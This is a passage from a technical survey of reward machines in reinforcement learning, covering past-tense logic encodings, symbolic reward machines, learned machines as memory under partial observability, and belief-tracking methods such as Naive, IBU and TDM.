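Past-tense formulas are easy to track because each one can be split into a condition on the present and a condition on the previous step. For "once", the rule is

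◇f ≡ f ∨ ⊖◇f.

The private bit b records whether the mug has fallen at some point. At each step, b is true if the mug falls now or if b was true one step ago. The more general operator "since" follows the rule f₁ S f₂ ≡ f₂ ∨ (f₁ ∧ ⊖(f₁ S f₂)), which also needs only one stored bit.

The 1996 method used these rules to build an enlarged decision process state by state. Each new state combined an old state with the parts of the formulas that were true of the path leading to it. One version first worked out which parts could still affect a future reward, and produced the smallest possible process. For example, if someone takes the box away for good, no reward can follow, so this version stops distinguishing mugs that have fallen from mugs that have not. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that this analysis can take time and space exponential in the length of the formulas.

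A year later, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) added the bits to the state as ordinary variables. The memory is therefore outside any automaton, but the policy can still test it. Together with the current state, the variables must be enough to evaluate every reward formula. Their values at one step must also be enough to compute their values at the next, which is why the stored variable is ⊖◇f instead of ◇f. It describes the past up to the previous step, and the reward test combines it with what is true now.

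This method adds at most one variable for each temporal operator and never lists the enlarged states one by one. But it adds the same variables to every state, so it generally can't produce the smallest process. Bacchus and colleagues expected planning algorithms to offset some of the extra size by ignoring variables that do not affect good decisions. They describe a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes every delivery too risky, a planner does not need to track when the order arrived. They left the comparison with the 1996 method to future experiments.

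### The size of the automaton

A formula with k temporal operators needs at most k bits, and a reward machine that stores every combination of them needs at most 2ᵏ states. Some tasks need that many states. To reward the robot for shutting the lid exactly ten steps after a drop, the machine has to store whether the mug fell at each of the last ten steps, which takes ten bits in a detector or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states. Moving the memory into the detector shortens the specification but does not reduce the number of situations a policy may have to distinguish. Bacchus and colleagues note that the optimal policy for this type of reward may have no compact form either.

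*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) compares formulas that refer only to the past with formulas that refer only to the future. "The lid is shut and the mug has never fallen" can be written in either form. Converting a past formula to a deterministic automaton, the type that reward machines use, gives a number of states that is at most exponential in the formula's length, compared with doubly exponential for a future formula. Ignoring constants, the bound for a formula of length 5 is 2⁵ = 32 states in the past form and 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion in the future form.

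The difference comes from the direction in which the automaton reads the trace. The usual conversion for future-tense formulas starts with an alternating automaton, a compact type that can require several continuations of a run to succeed at once. Two further conversions follow, and each can increase the size exponentially. For a past-tense formula, De Giacomo and colleagues replace every past operator with its future counterpart, which gives a formula about the reversed trace. They build an alternating automaton for that formula, then use a 1981 result to convert it into a deterministic automaton for the reverse of its language, which is at most exponentially larger. Because the two reversals cancel, the final automaton reads the trace in its original order, and the construction has only one exponential step.

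These are worst-case bounds, and the automaton for "never dropped" is tiny in either form. The two logics can express the same tasks, but the best known translation between them can be triply exponential, so it makes no sense to rewrite a future-tense task in the past tense just to get a smaller automaton. The saving applies to tasks that people naturally describe in terms of the past, such as "every time you took the bus, you had bought a new ticket beforehand".

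Basic past-tense logic is slightly less expressive than a reward machine. Thiébaux and colleagues note that it cannot express a reward for keeping a condition true for an even number of steps, whereas a small automaton can do so by switching between two states while the condition holds. De Giacomo and colleagues show that adding regular expressions to the logic removes this limitation.

### Reuse and inspection

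A detector that reports "mug ever dropped" can serve many reward machines without any of them needing a failure state. But "mug dropped" is more flexible, because a machine that reads the momentary event can also track "dropped twice" or "dropped since the last cleaning". The detector's private bit stays at 1 after the first drop, so a machine that reads it can work out only when that drop happened. The bit must also be reset separately at the start of each episode, whereas a reward machine returns to its initial state by definition.

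Parts of a reward machine can also be reused. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) builds a separate automaton for each reward formula. To add a reward, the designer minimises one new automaton and combines it with the existing process, and the result is as small as possible if the existing process was.

The table of the first mug machine shows that a drop leads to a state with no way out, while the second encoding puts that rule in the detector's code. But a large automaton can be hard to read too, because each state stands for a combination of many facts. Brindise and colleagues argue that a single automaton state obscures how an agent met a specification, and propose tracking each part of the formula separately. In their example, an agent must collect key A and key B. Once it has key A, their record marks "eventually key A"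 as true, and "eventually key B" and the whole task as open. A few named bits in a detector could be just as readable if the designer displays them.

### lost_y_key: an event that depends on the machine for its meaning

The division of work between detector and machine can also make an event's name misleading. In the system built by Creus Castanver and colleagues, a language model writes both the reward machine and the detector. In one task, the agent must pick up a yellow key, open a yellow door and then do the same with a red key and door. The detector's lost_y_key function returns true whenever the agent is not carrying the yellow key, even if the agent has never had it. The function is the exact negation of another, got_y_key.

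At the start of an episode, lost_y_key is therefore true although the agent has never touched the key. This does no harm because the machine doesn't use the function in its first state, u0. Picking up the key moves the machine to u1 with a reward of 0.1. If the agent is not carrying the key in u1, it has lost the key, and the machine returns to u0 with a reward of −0.1. Opening the yellow door moves the machine to u2, where it doesn't use the function either, so the agent can put down the key without a penalty.

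The function means "lost" only in combination with u1, which records that the agent had the key. The prompts encourage this division by limiting the functions to a short list of attributes of the current environment, such as the agent's position and the object it carries, none of which records the past. The prompts are less clear about whether events are momentary or lasting. The prompt for writing functions refers to whether a condition "holds" in the current state, while the prompt for checking them refers to whether it "becomes true".

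Testing lost_y_key on its own, against the ordinary meaning of its name, would reveal an error at the first step of every episode. If another designer reused the function in a one-state machine that gives −0.1 for a lost key, that machine would penalise the agent at every step before it found the key. The original machine also keeps no record of the loss once it has returned to u0, so it could not support a later reward for never having lost the key.

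### Recovering from a wrong label

An error in a raw label has the same effect in both mug encodings. One false report of "mug dropped" sends the first machine to u1 or, in the second encoding, sets the private bit to 1, and nothing reverses either change. If the detector has an independent 2% chance of a false report at each step, a 50-step episode in which the mug is never dropped loses its reward with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

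To test the effect on learning, Parac and Ardon flipped labels at a rate of 2% in their grid world, using a machine that treated every label as correct. In a task that required the agent to visit six objects in a set order of colours, the success rate fell from 0.99 without the added noise to 0.55. In a task with forbidden objects, it fell from 0.95 to 0.70. Keeping a probability for each machine state made the drop smaller in both tasks.

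The encodings behave differently if the detector can revise its output about past events. A detector that stores the whole video could reassess "mug ever dropped" at each step, and a clear image at step 4 might correct a mistake made at step 2. The two-state machine uses the event only when the robot shuts the lid, so the correction comes in time. A machine that enters a permanent failure state at the first report of a drop stays there even after the correction.

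A designer can also build recovery into the machine. If lost_y_key is wrongly true for one step while the agent is in u1, the machine goes back to u0 and subtracts 0.1. At the next step got_y_key is true, so the machine returns to u1 and adds 0.1. This works because the agent is still holding the key at the next step, so the event can be detected again. It would not work for a momentary event such as a fall.

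### A memory test with shuffled images

Parac and Ardon tested a third condition with shuffled images from the triangle-then-circle task, besides the ordinary images and the yellow markers. They used the vision-language model's own labels to find when the agent reached the triangle. The model then estimated progress separately before and after that moment, and the correlation with the true order rose to 0.986.

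| Condition | Where the past is stored | Correlation (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary images | nowhere | 0.541 (0.028) |
| visited objects turn yellow | in each image | 0.878 (0.006) |
| episode split at the subgoal | in the boundary between the two parts | 0.986 (0.002) |

The split serves as a machine state because it records whether the agent has already reached the triangle. The model then only has to estimate how close the agent is to one object.

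Part of the improvement may come from how the score is calculated. If a task has two equally long parts and every estimate in the second ranks above every estimate in the first, the correlation is about 0.75 even when the order within each part is random. Reaching 0.986 would still require good estimates within the parts. Splitting the task could also help just by making each question simpler. Parac and Ardon tested this on "reach a red object or a triangle", a task that doesn't require memory. Separate questions scored 0.944 and a single combined question scored 0.931, so simpler questions made little difference there. All these scores measure progress estimates on successful episodes, not how well an agent learns from them.

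### Symbolic reward machines

If the automaton holds all the memory, the detector only has to test the current state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) builds those tests into the automaton and removes the separate detector. Each transition has a guard, a logical formula about the state that the environment outputs. The machine follows the transition whose guard is true and gives that transition's reward.

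A symbolic reward machine consists of a logic, a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of guarded transitions and an output function for rewards. Each input leads from the current state to exactly one next state, because guards leading to different next states can never be true together and at least one guard must be true for every input. Krug and Neider use linear real arithmetic, in which a guard can compare sums of numerical variables. In their office world, the agent has to visit one office, then another, and return to its starting position, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. An ordinary reward machine needs a detector that reports each location by name, whereas the symbolic version tests the coordinates x and y directly.

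The motivation for the design is that detectors are hard to reuse. A detector has to be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each one, so someone must either keep extending it or anticipate every task. Without a suitable detector, an ordinary reward machine can't even express a Markovian task such as rewarding the agent for being in one particular square.

For the mug task, a guard could test whether the gripper is empty and the mug is less than 2 cm above the table. A machine state could record that the robot was holding the mug one step earlier. Together, they show that the mug has left the gripper, but not whether the robot let go on purpose, because the guards do not read actions. To tell a deliberate release from a drop, the designer would have to add something to the state, such as the mug's speed on landing.

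Krug and Neider also give a version of Q-learning for these machines and prove that it converges to an optimal policy under the usual Q-learning conditions. The proof pairs environment states with machine states, as in the standard construction. It assumes that the agent observes the environment state itself, so it does not cover a robot whose camera cannot see into the box.

Their algorithm also learns from each move as if the machine had been in each of its states, a technique used in earlier work on reward machines. In the first mug encoding, one carry made in u0 would also update the estimates for u1. If the detector kept a private bit, the learner could still do this for the states of the visible machine, but not for the other value of the bit unless it had the detector's rule for updating that bit.

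A second algorithm learns the machine itself, starting from a single state. Whenever the machine's rewards differ from the environment's, the algorithm stores that episode as a counterexample and searches for a machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far. The user supplies either the possible guards or templates whose values the algorithm fills in. In Krug and Neider's experiments, the symbolic methods outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and matched existing reward machine methods, in both discrete and continuous worlds. The approach suits coordinates well, but writing "the mug is in the box" as a formula over camera pixels would be much harder.

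An earlier design by Zhou and Li, also called a symbolic reward machine, instead lets its guards and reward functions read the entire sequence of states and actions so far. Krug and Neider observe that, in theory, such a design does not need the automaton if it has suitable reward functions.

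## Reward machines as memory when the events are visible and the world is not

A reward machine can also help an agent remember parts of the world that are out of view. Its states then record what the agent has seen, including facts that the reward does not depend on. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) developed this use with a detector that reads only the agent's observations and actions, so it adds nothing to what the agent's sensors already provide. A detector that reads the world state can give the agent extra information, and the agent may then come to depend on that detector.

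### The cookie domain

The main example is a grid world with an orange, a green and a blue room, connected by a hallway. The agent sees only what is in the room it occupies. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. The agent receives a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random. Each episode lasts 5,000 steps and starts with no cookie. Each move has a 5% chance of failing.

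The detector reports seven events. Four give the agent's location (the hallway or one of the rooms). One is "cookie in this room", and the other two, "button pressed" and "cookie eaten", refer to the agent's latest action. The agent could work out all seven from its last two observations and the action between them. The detector has no event for "the cookie is in the green room", and an agent in the hallway cannot see whether that is true.

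A one-state machine can produce the correct output by giving a reward of 1 whenever the label contains "cookie eaten", but it does not help an agent in the hallway decide where to go. The four-state machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues produces the same rewards and also tracks the cookie. The table shows the machine's states during a run in which the agent looks in the wrong room first.

| What the agent does | Label | Machine state afterwards | Where the cookie may be |
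|---|---|---|---|
| starts in the hallway | {hallway} | u0 | nowhere |
| enters the orange room | {orange} | u0 | nowhere |
| presses the button | {orange, button pressed} | u1 | green or blue |
| returns to the hallway | {hallway} | u1 | green or blue |
| finds the blue room empty | {blue} | u2 | green |
| returns to the hallway | {hallway} | u2 | green |
| sees the cookie in the green room | {green, cookie in this room} | u2 | green |
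| eats the cookie | {green, cookie eaten} | u0 | nowhere |

If the agent finds the green room empty first, the machine moves from u1 to u3, which means the cookie is in the blue room. Pressing the button again in u2 or u3 returns the machine to u1. The machine state differs on each of the three visits to the hallway, even though the label is the same.

### Perfect reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole observation history does. Write xₜ for the machine state at step t. For every history that any policy can produce, a perfect machine satisfies

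Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ).

When an agent steps from the hallway into the green room, the probability that it sees a cookie there is 0 in u0, 1/2 in u1, 1 in u2 and 0 in u3, and no further detail of the history would improve these predictions. The one-state machine cannot distinguish the four cases, so it is not perfect. A perfect machine's predictions can still be probabilistic, because the coin flip after a button press and the 5% of failed moves remain random.

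An optimal policy that uses only the observation o and the state u of a perfect machine is also optimal among all policies that use the full history. This is because the pair ⟨o, u⟩ predicts the next observation and reward, and the next observation then determines the label and the next machine state, so the pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process.

An imperfect machine can still support an optimal policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe a three-state machine for an agent that always checks the blue room first, with states for "press the button", "try the blue room" and "go to the green room". These states are enough to act optimally, but the machine has no state for an agent that has found the green room empty and should now expect the cookie in the blue one. They did not search for machines of this kind because comparing two candidates would require computing the best policy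 for each.

If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, a perfect machine exists for some choice of detector. A belief is a probability distribution over world states given the history. The proof uses one machine state for each belief and one event for each pair of action and observation, so each label determines the next belief from the current one. In the cookie domain, the agent always sees its own position, and only four beliefs about the cookie are possible.

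Noisy sensors can produce infinitely many beliefs. Suppose the mug is equally likely to be inside or outside a shut box, and a scale under the box is right with probability 0.8 at each step, independently of earlier readings. Once the scale has read "heavy" n more times than "light", the odds that the mug is inside are 4ⁿ to 1. Each value of n gives a different prediction for the next reading, so no finite machine is perfect.

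### Learning the machine from traces

Fitting a model of the next observation for every candidate machine would be expensive, especially if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead use a condition that every perfect machine meets, which is that it predicts as well as possible which labels can come next. For a machine state u and a label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that ever follow σ in the training traces when the machine is in u. The learning problem is to find a machine, with at most a chosen number of states, that minimises

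Σ log |N(xₜ, σₜ)|

over all steps of all traces. This is the same as maximising the likelihood of the next label if every label in N is equally probable.

In the hallway, the one-state machine must allow six next labels: the hallway, the orange room, and the green and blue rooms with or without a cookie. Each hallway step therefore adds log 6 ≈ 1.79 to the objective being minimised. The four-state machine also allows six labels in u1, but only four in u0, u2 and u3, where a hallway step adds log 4 ≈ 1.39. In u2, for example, the green room must contain a cookie and the blue room must not. The objective therefore favours states that track the cookie, although the reward does not require them.

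The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly makes the single change to a transition that lowers the objective most. When no change helps, it restarts from another random machine. To save time, the program deletes consecutive repeats of a label, which reduces a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000. If the agent later receives a label that the machine had ruled out, the program adds the new trace and searches again. If the new machine is better, it replaces the old one, and the agent relearns its policy from scratch.

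With enough varied data, every perfect machine within the size limit minimises the objective, but an imperfect machine may also minimise it. Toro Icarte and colleagues show this with a world in which an invisible force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up. A button turns the force on or off. A perfect machine needs two states, one for each setting. The button changes how likely the agent is to reach the cookie, but the agent can reach it in either setting. The set of possible labels is therefore the same in both states, so separating them does not lower the objective.

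Partial observability also causes problems when an agent learns from each move as if the machine had been in every state. An agent that enters the green room and sees a cookie must have been in u1 or u2. Using that move to update u0 would make looking for cookies before pressing the button seem worthwhile. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore skip the update for any machine state in which the move's label was never seen. This rule fails in the world with the invisible force, where moves made while the force is on would still update the estimates for when it is off.

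### Comparisons with learned memory

In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their method with four reinforcement learning baselines. A3C, ACER and PPO used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, as memory, while DDQN received the last ten observations. The tests covered the cookie domain and two other worlds with the same layout. In one, a symbol in the first room shows which object to visit. In the other, the agent must find two keys, carry them one at a time and open two doors.

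The baselines outperformed random behaviour but made little progress in any of the three worlds. The agents with learned reward machines came close to optimal behaviour in the cookie and symbol worlds, and the improved search in the 2021 paper reached optimal behaviour in the cookie world. The plots favour the baselines because they show the baselines' best run at each point but the median run for the new method. The baselines also received the labels, so the new method's advantage did not come from extra information.

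The advantage came from how the learner used the machine as well as from memory. In the two-key world, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the same handmade perfect machine to two learners. One used a single network for all machine states, and the other used a separate network for each state and shared experience among the networks. After a million training steps, the first learner took 102 steps to finish an episode and the second took 83. Early in training, the first learner spent much of its time pushing against the second door without a key.

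Later work makes the recurrent baselines' failure look less fundamental. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) found that a carefully designed recurrent learner beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 partially observable environments, although those methods came from other lines of work.

Poor exploration can also look like poor memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must find an object near the start and remember it until it reaches a junction. An LSTM learner succeeded 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations, the same network succeeded 98% of the time. The LSTM had enough capacity for the task, but without the bonus the agent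 had not learned to look at the object. The 2019 experiments did not include such a bonus, so either poor exploration or poor memory could explain their results.

Malegaonkar and colleagues give another example of a reward that does not indicate what the agent should remember. An agent has to discover an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. A one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 at the visible goal reproduces the reward without storing any of the path. Without a bonus, the five types of memory network succeeded 14% to 20% of the time. With an extra reward of 0.1 for progress along the path, the best of them succeeded 75% of the time.

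Recurrent learners still do worse in some recent comparisons. Parac and colleagues learned reward machines from noisy labels, and their method outperformed a recurrent version of PPO. Reward machines therefore remain useful as memory where good events are available, but the 2019 results do not show that recurrent networks cannot solve such tasks.

### The detector as an information channel

The cookie detector summarizes the agent's own observations. Suppose a designer replaces it with one that reads the simulator and adds the events "cookie in green room" and "cookie in blue room", which are detected regardless of where the agent is. The label after a button press now reveals the cookie's location. The agent gets this information even if the policy receives only the machine state, because the machine can move straight from u0 to u2 or u3.

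Suppose also that the button is 8 steps from the cookie's position in either room, that the two positions are 6 steps apart, and that moves never fail. An agent with the new labels always reaches the cookie in 8 steps. An agent with only its own observations needs 8 steps half the time and 14 the other half, or 11 on average. The walk back to the button takes another 8 steps, so the first agent can eat about 312 cookies in an episode and the second about 263. No amount of training or memory can close this gap, because the second agent's history does not contain the missing information.

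This gap is an example of Li and colleagues' result that true labels can change the best achievable behaviour in a partially observable world but not in a fully observable one. In a fully observable world, for every policy that uses the labels, there is one that doesn't use them and has the same behaviour and expected return.

The theorem holds because the true label is a fixed function of the state before the action, the action and the state after it. All three are in the agent's history, so a policy that uses labels can be rewritten as one that computes them from the history. The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour, not how easily an agent learns it. For example, a mining robot that always sees its position may be unable to tell gold from worthless pyrite. But if the gold is in the same cells in every episode, the best policy goes to those cells. Labels could help the robot find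 that policy sooner, but they would not improve it.

A world with two permanent, equally likely states that look the same to the agent is a sufficient counterexample for the partially observed case. Each state has a different correct action, which earns 1, and the other action earns 0. A single event is true in the first state and false in the second. Without labels, the agent can only guess, and it earns 5 on average over ten steps. With labels, it still has to guess its first action, but the label that follows identifies the state, so it earns 9.5 on average.

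The example works only if the policy does not take past rewards as input, because the first reward would identify the state just as well as the label does. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) examines policies whose input includes the rewards accumulated so far. Such a policy still needs a reward signal after deployment, and the best policy may change if only an estimate of the reward is available.

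### Training with labels and acting without them

An agent trained with state-reading labels may fail completely when those labels are removed. In the modified cookie domain, the agent learns to press the button in u0, go to the green room in u2 and go to the blue room in u3. Without the two new events, the machine stays in u0 after a button press, so the agent keeps pressing the button, which only replaces the cookie, until the episode ends with no reward. Detecting the same two events from the agent's observations would not help, because the agent never leaves the orange room to look for the cookie. Detectors that language models write as functions of the simulator carry the same risk.

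A common response is to train an expert with the extra information and then train a second policy, the student, to imitate it without that information. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes this approach in robotics and autonomous driving, where the expert may use the simulator's state or sensors that are too expensive for the final system. However, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) notes that two situations can look the same to the student but require different actions from the expert. After a button press, the cookie expert goes to the green room half the time and the blue room otherwise, so the student can only learn to choose at random. The expert also never enters the wrong room, so its demonstrations do not show what to do there.

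Asking the expert for advice in the situations the student reaches solves the second problem, because the expert would send a student in an empty blue room to the green one. But it does not teach the student to gather information that the expert already has. Suppose a screen near the button shows where the cookie is, and looking at it adds 2 steps. A student who looks at it would reach the cookie in 10 steps instead of an average of 11, but the expert never advises looking. *Racing the Clock* (2026) uses "imitation gap" for the problem that a better-informed expert may not be the best teacher for a student with partial information.

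Using the extra information to train the policy is safer than making it an input. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) formally models this situation, in which the extra information and the rewards are available during training but not when the policy is deployed. One option is to give the true labels to a value function, which estimates future reward during training, while the policy receives only observations. Li and colleagues instead use the true labels only to compute the training reward. An agent trained this way in the cookie domain would have to learn to search both rooms, because its policy never receives the cookie's location from the simulator.

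## Tracking a hidden event with a belief over machine states

An agent that acts without the true labels may not know which state its reward machine is in, but it can keep a belief that assigns a probability to each machine state. If the gripper sensor in the mug task flickers, for example, the robot might give probability 0.9 to u0 (no drop so far) and 0.1 to u1 (a drop). Li and colleagues worked out what kind of problem such an agent faces and compared three ways to compute the belief. Their agents are given the reward machine, while agents in later work also learn it from unreliable labels.

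### A partially observable process over pairs of states

The set-up has four parts: an environment without rewards, a reward machine, the true detector L, and the abstraction model M, which computes an estimate from the observation history hₜ. The true labels determine the reward, but the agent never receives them. Li and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩. The transition probabilities and rewards are those of the standard construction for a visible world, and the observation probabilities are

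ω′(o | ⟨s, u⟩) = ω(o | s).

The observation depends only on the world state, so the agent must infer the machine state from what it has seen and done. Two problems are equivalent if every policy for one has a counterpart for the other that acts identically after the same history and has the same expected return.

The abstraction model M is not part of this process, so replacing it with any other abstraction model leaves the best achievable behaviour unchanged (Theorem 4.2). M's output is a function of the history, so a policy that uses M behaves the same as one that computes M's output from the history. A good abstraction model can therefore only make a good policy easier to learn, although in practice this can determine whether the agent learns the task at all.

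An agent that knew p, ω and L could keep an exact belief b over the pairs. After action aₜ and observation oₜ₊₁, the new belief in ⟨s′, u′⟩ is proportional to

ω(oₜ₊₁ | s′) × Σ bₜ(s, u) p(s′ | s, aₜ),

where the sum runs over the pairs ⟨s, u⟩ for which δᵤ(u, L(s, aₜ, s′)) = u′. Adding up the result over all world states gives Pr(uₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁), the correct belief over machine states. A reinforcement learning agent rarely knows these functions, and the sum is hopeless when the world has too many states to list. Li and colleagues therefore estimate Pr(uₜ | hₜ) without tracking the world state.

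The policy receives both the history and the estimated belief, because the belief alone can omit useful facts. For example, a miner that believes there is a 0.3 chance it has found gold also needs to remember where it has already dug.

### Naive, IBU and TDM

The simplest method, **Naive**, trusts the best guess. The abstraction model outputs one label at each step, and the machine reads it as if it were true:

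û₀ = u0, and ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ)).

Naive cannot express doubt, and one wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode.

**Independent belief updating (IBU)** uses an abstraction model that gives a probability M(hₜ)[σ] to each possible label σ. All the belief starts on u0. At each later step,

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) × M(hₜ)[σ],

where the sum runs over every machine state u′ and label σ with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u. Multiplying the two probabilities treats the uncertainty at each step as independent of the uncertainty at earlier steps.

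**Temporal dependency modelling (TDM)** skips the labels. Its abstraction model takes the whole history and outputs a probability for each machine state, so

bₜ = M(hₜ).

Such a model could be a recurrent network trained on histories paired with the true machine states, or a program that combines a detector's outputs and corrects for the dependence between them.

### Digging twice in the same place

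Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it digs up at least one piece of gold and takes it to a depot. Four cells of its small grid contain gold and two contain pyrite. The robot's abstraction model gives each cell a probability of containing gold.

Suppose the robot digs at a cell that has gold with probability 0.3. IBU moves 0.3 of the belief to the state "has gold". If the robot digs there again, IBU moves 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, which brings the total to 0.51. After k digs at that cell, the belief in "has gold" is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

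| Digs at the same cell | IBU's belief in having gold | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The correct probability stays at 0.3 because either all the digs yield gold or none does. If the first dig yielded no gold, the second won't either, so the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0, not 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3.

IBU's formula is right when each step is a separate chance for the event to happen, as when a mug may slip at any step of a long carry. But if the robot checks the same mug for a crack 50 times, using the same blurred image, and each check gives a 2% probability, the probability of a crack should still be 2%. Mistaking repeated checks for separate chances is especially likely with lasting events, because the agent can query the detector about the same fact at every step.

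The trained agents behaved consistently with these calculations. With Naive, the robot typically dug at a nearby cell that had a 0.6 probability of gold, which the method rounded up to certainty, and went straight to the depot with pyrite. With IBU, it dug repeatedly in the same places, which raised the belief without any penalty, whereas each move carried a penalty of 0.02. TDM updated the belief only on the first dig at a cell, and its robot dug at several different cells before leaving.

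### Consistency

The three methods use different kinds of abstraction model, so Li and colleagues ask what each could do with an ideal one. A method is **consistent** if there is an abstraction model that lets it output exactly Pr(uₜ | hₜ) after every possible history.

| Method | Fully observable world | Partially observable world |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | consistent | not always |
| IBU | consistent | not always |
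| TDM | consistent | consistent |

In a fully observable world, the history determines every true label, so an ideal abstraction model outputs that label with certainty, and both Naive and IBU track the machine's state exactly. The mining robot's world is fully observable because the robot sees its position and the gold never moves, so its false beliefs come from errors in the abstraction model.

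Even the best possible model can fail under partial observability. In the earlier world with two permanent, equally likely states that look the same to the agent, event A is true only in the first state. The machine moves from u0 to u1 when A holds and stays there. The correct belief in u1 is therefore 0.5 at every step after the start, but Naive can output only 0 or 1.

The counterexample for IBU changes one detail so that each observation now reveals the world state with probability 0.5. Suppose the first observation reveals nothing and the next one reveals the second state, where A is false. The correct belief in u1 is 0.5 after the first observation, then drops to 0 after the next because A was never true. IBU cannot make this correction because it only moves belief along the machine's transitions, and none leads out of u1. Its belief in u1 therefore stays at 0.5 or more, whatever the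 abstraction model outputs.

The exact update over pairs handles this case. After the first observation, it assigns probability 0.5 to the pair of the first world state and u1, and 0.5 to the pair of the second world state and u0. The revealing observation is impossible in the first world state, so the probability of that pair drops to 0. IBU has discarded the world states, so it cannot identify which part of its belief the new observation contradicts.

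The mug machine has the same weakness because no transition leads out of u1. If an unclear image leaves an even chance that the mug fell, IBU assigns u1 a probability of at least 0.5 for the rest of the episode, even if later evidence proves that the mug never fell.

TDM is consistent almost by definition, because its ideal abstraction model is the function that returns Pr(uₜ | hₜ), but that function may still be hard to learn. TDM leaves the entire inference to a model trained for one reward machine, whereas Naive and IBU can reuse a detector of named events, including a general vision-language model, with any reward machine that uses those events. Li and colleagues also warn that some machine transitions may be too rare in the training data for TDM to learn.

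### Experiments in four domains

Gold Mining was the smallest test, with Q-learning and handmade abstraction models. The other three used neural networks:

- In **Traffic Light**, a car with only a forward-facing camera must collect a package and drive home, earning 1 for each stage. The durations of the green and red lights vary at random. A penalty for running a red light arrives only when the car gets home.
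- In **Kitchen**, a cleaning agent starts in the foyer and earns 1 for leaving the house once three chores are done. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3. Opening the kitchen door and doing each chore cost 0.05.
- In **Colour Matching**, a simulated robot car reads the name of one of 18 colours, must touch the pillar of that colour and then enter a portal. Touching a wrong pillar costs 0.2.

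In each of these three domains, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes from a random policy and recorded the true labels and machine states. The episodes contained 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They trained the abstraction models for all three methods on these episodes, then trained the policies with PPO. One comparison agent received the true labels. Another, called "Memory only", had a recurrent memory but no machine state. The learning curves average 8 runs.

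TDM learned about as fast as the agent with the true labels and reached similar performance in all four domains. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them. Naive and IBU succeeded in some domains and failed in others.

| Domain | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs at one doubtful cell, then leaves | digs repeatedly at the same cells | digs at several cells |
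| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

When the car reverses through the intersection, it cannot see the light. The chance that the light is red tends to be below 50%, so Naive always predicts no violation. It therefore predicts the same machine state after legal and illegal crossings, which makes it harder for the learner to connect the later penalty with the crossing. IBU keeps some probability on a violation, and its agent learned to face the light and wait.

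IBU failed in the kitchen task, while Naive succeeded. An agent outside the kitchen gets no new information about the chores, so the best abstraction model gives each one a 1/3 chance of being done at every step. In an earlier workshop paper, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) calculate that IBU's belief that a given chore is done becomes 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps. After ten steps, the belief is 0.98 for each chore and about 0.95 for all three together, when the correct values are 1/3 and 1/27. The agent can become nearly certain that the kitchen is clean by wandering around outside it. The error is in the belief, and the agent acts sensibly on it, so whether this counts as gaming the task is a separate question.

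Naive succeeded by luck. It rounds the 1/3 probability that each chore is done down to "not done", which is often wrong but sends the agent into the kitchen, where it can see which chores are done. If chores were usually done already, the same rounding would keep the agent out.

Li and colleagues also tested the beliefs directly on 100 episodes per domain from a random policy. They scored each method by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true machine state. To avoid infinite penalties when Naive was wrong, they counted any probability below 0.01 as 0.01. TDM still had the best score in every domain.

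However, an accurate belief was not always necessary. In Colour Matching, Naive and IBU tracked the machine state poorly on random episodes, but their agents learned effective policies. The detector was least certain when the car was near the threshold distance for touching a pillar, and a trained agent could remove that uncertainty by driving closer.

The failure of the memory-only agent is weaker evidence. That agent did not use the 2,000 labelled episodes, and training adjusted its memory over windows of only four steps, which makes links between distant events hard to learn. The comparison shows that the machine and the labelled data together helped a lot, but not that a recurrent policy must fail without them.

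### True rewards during training

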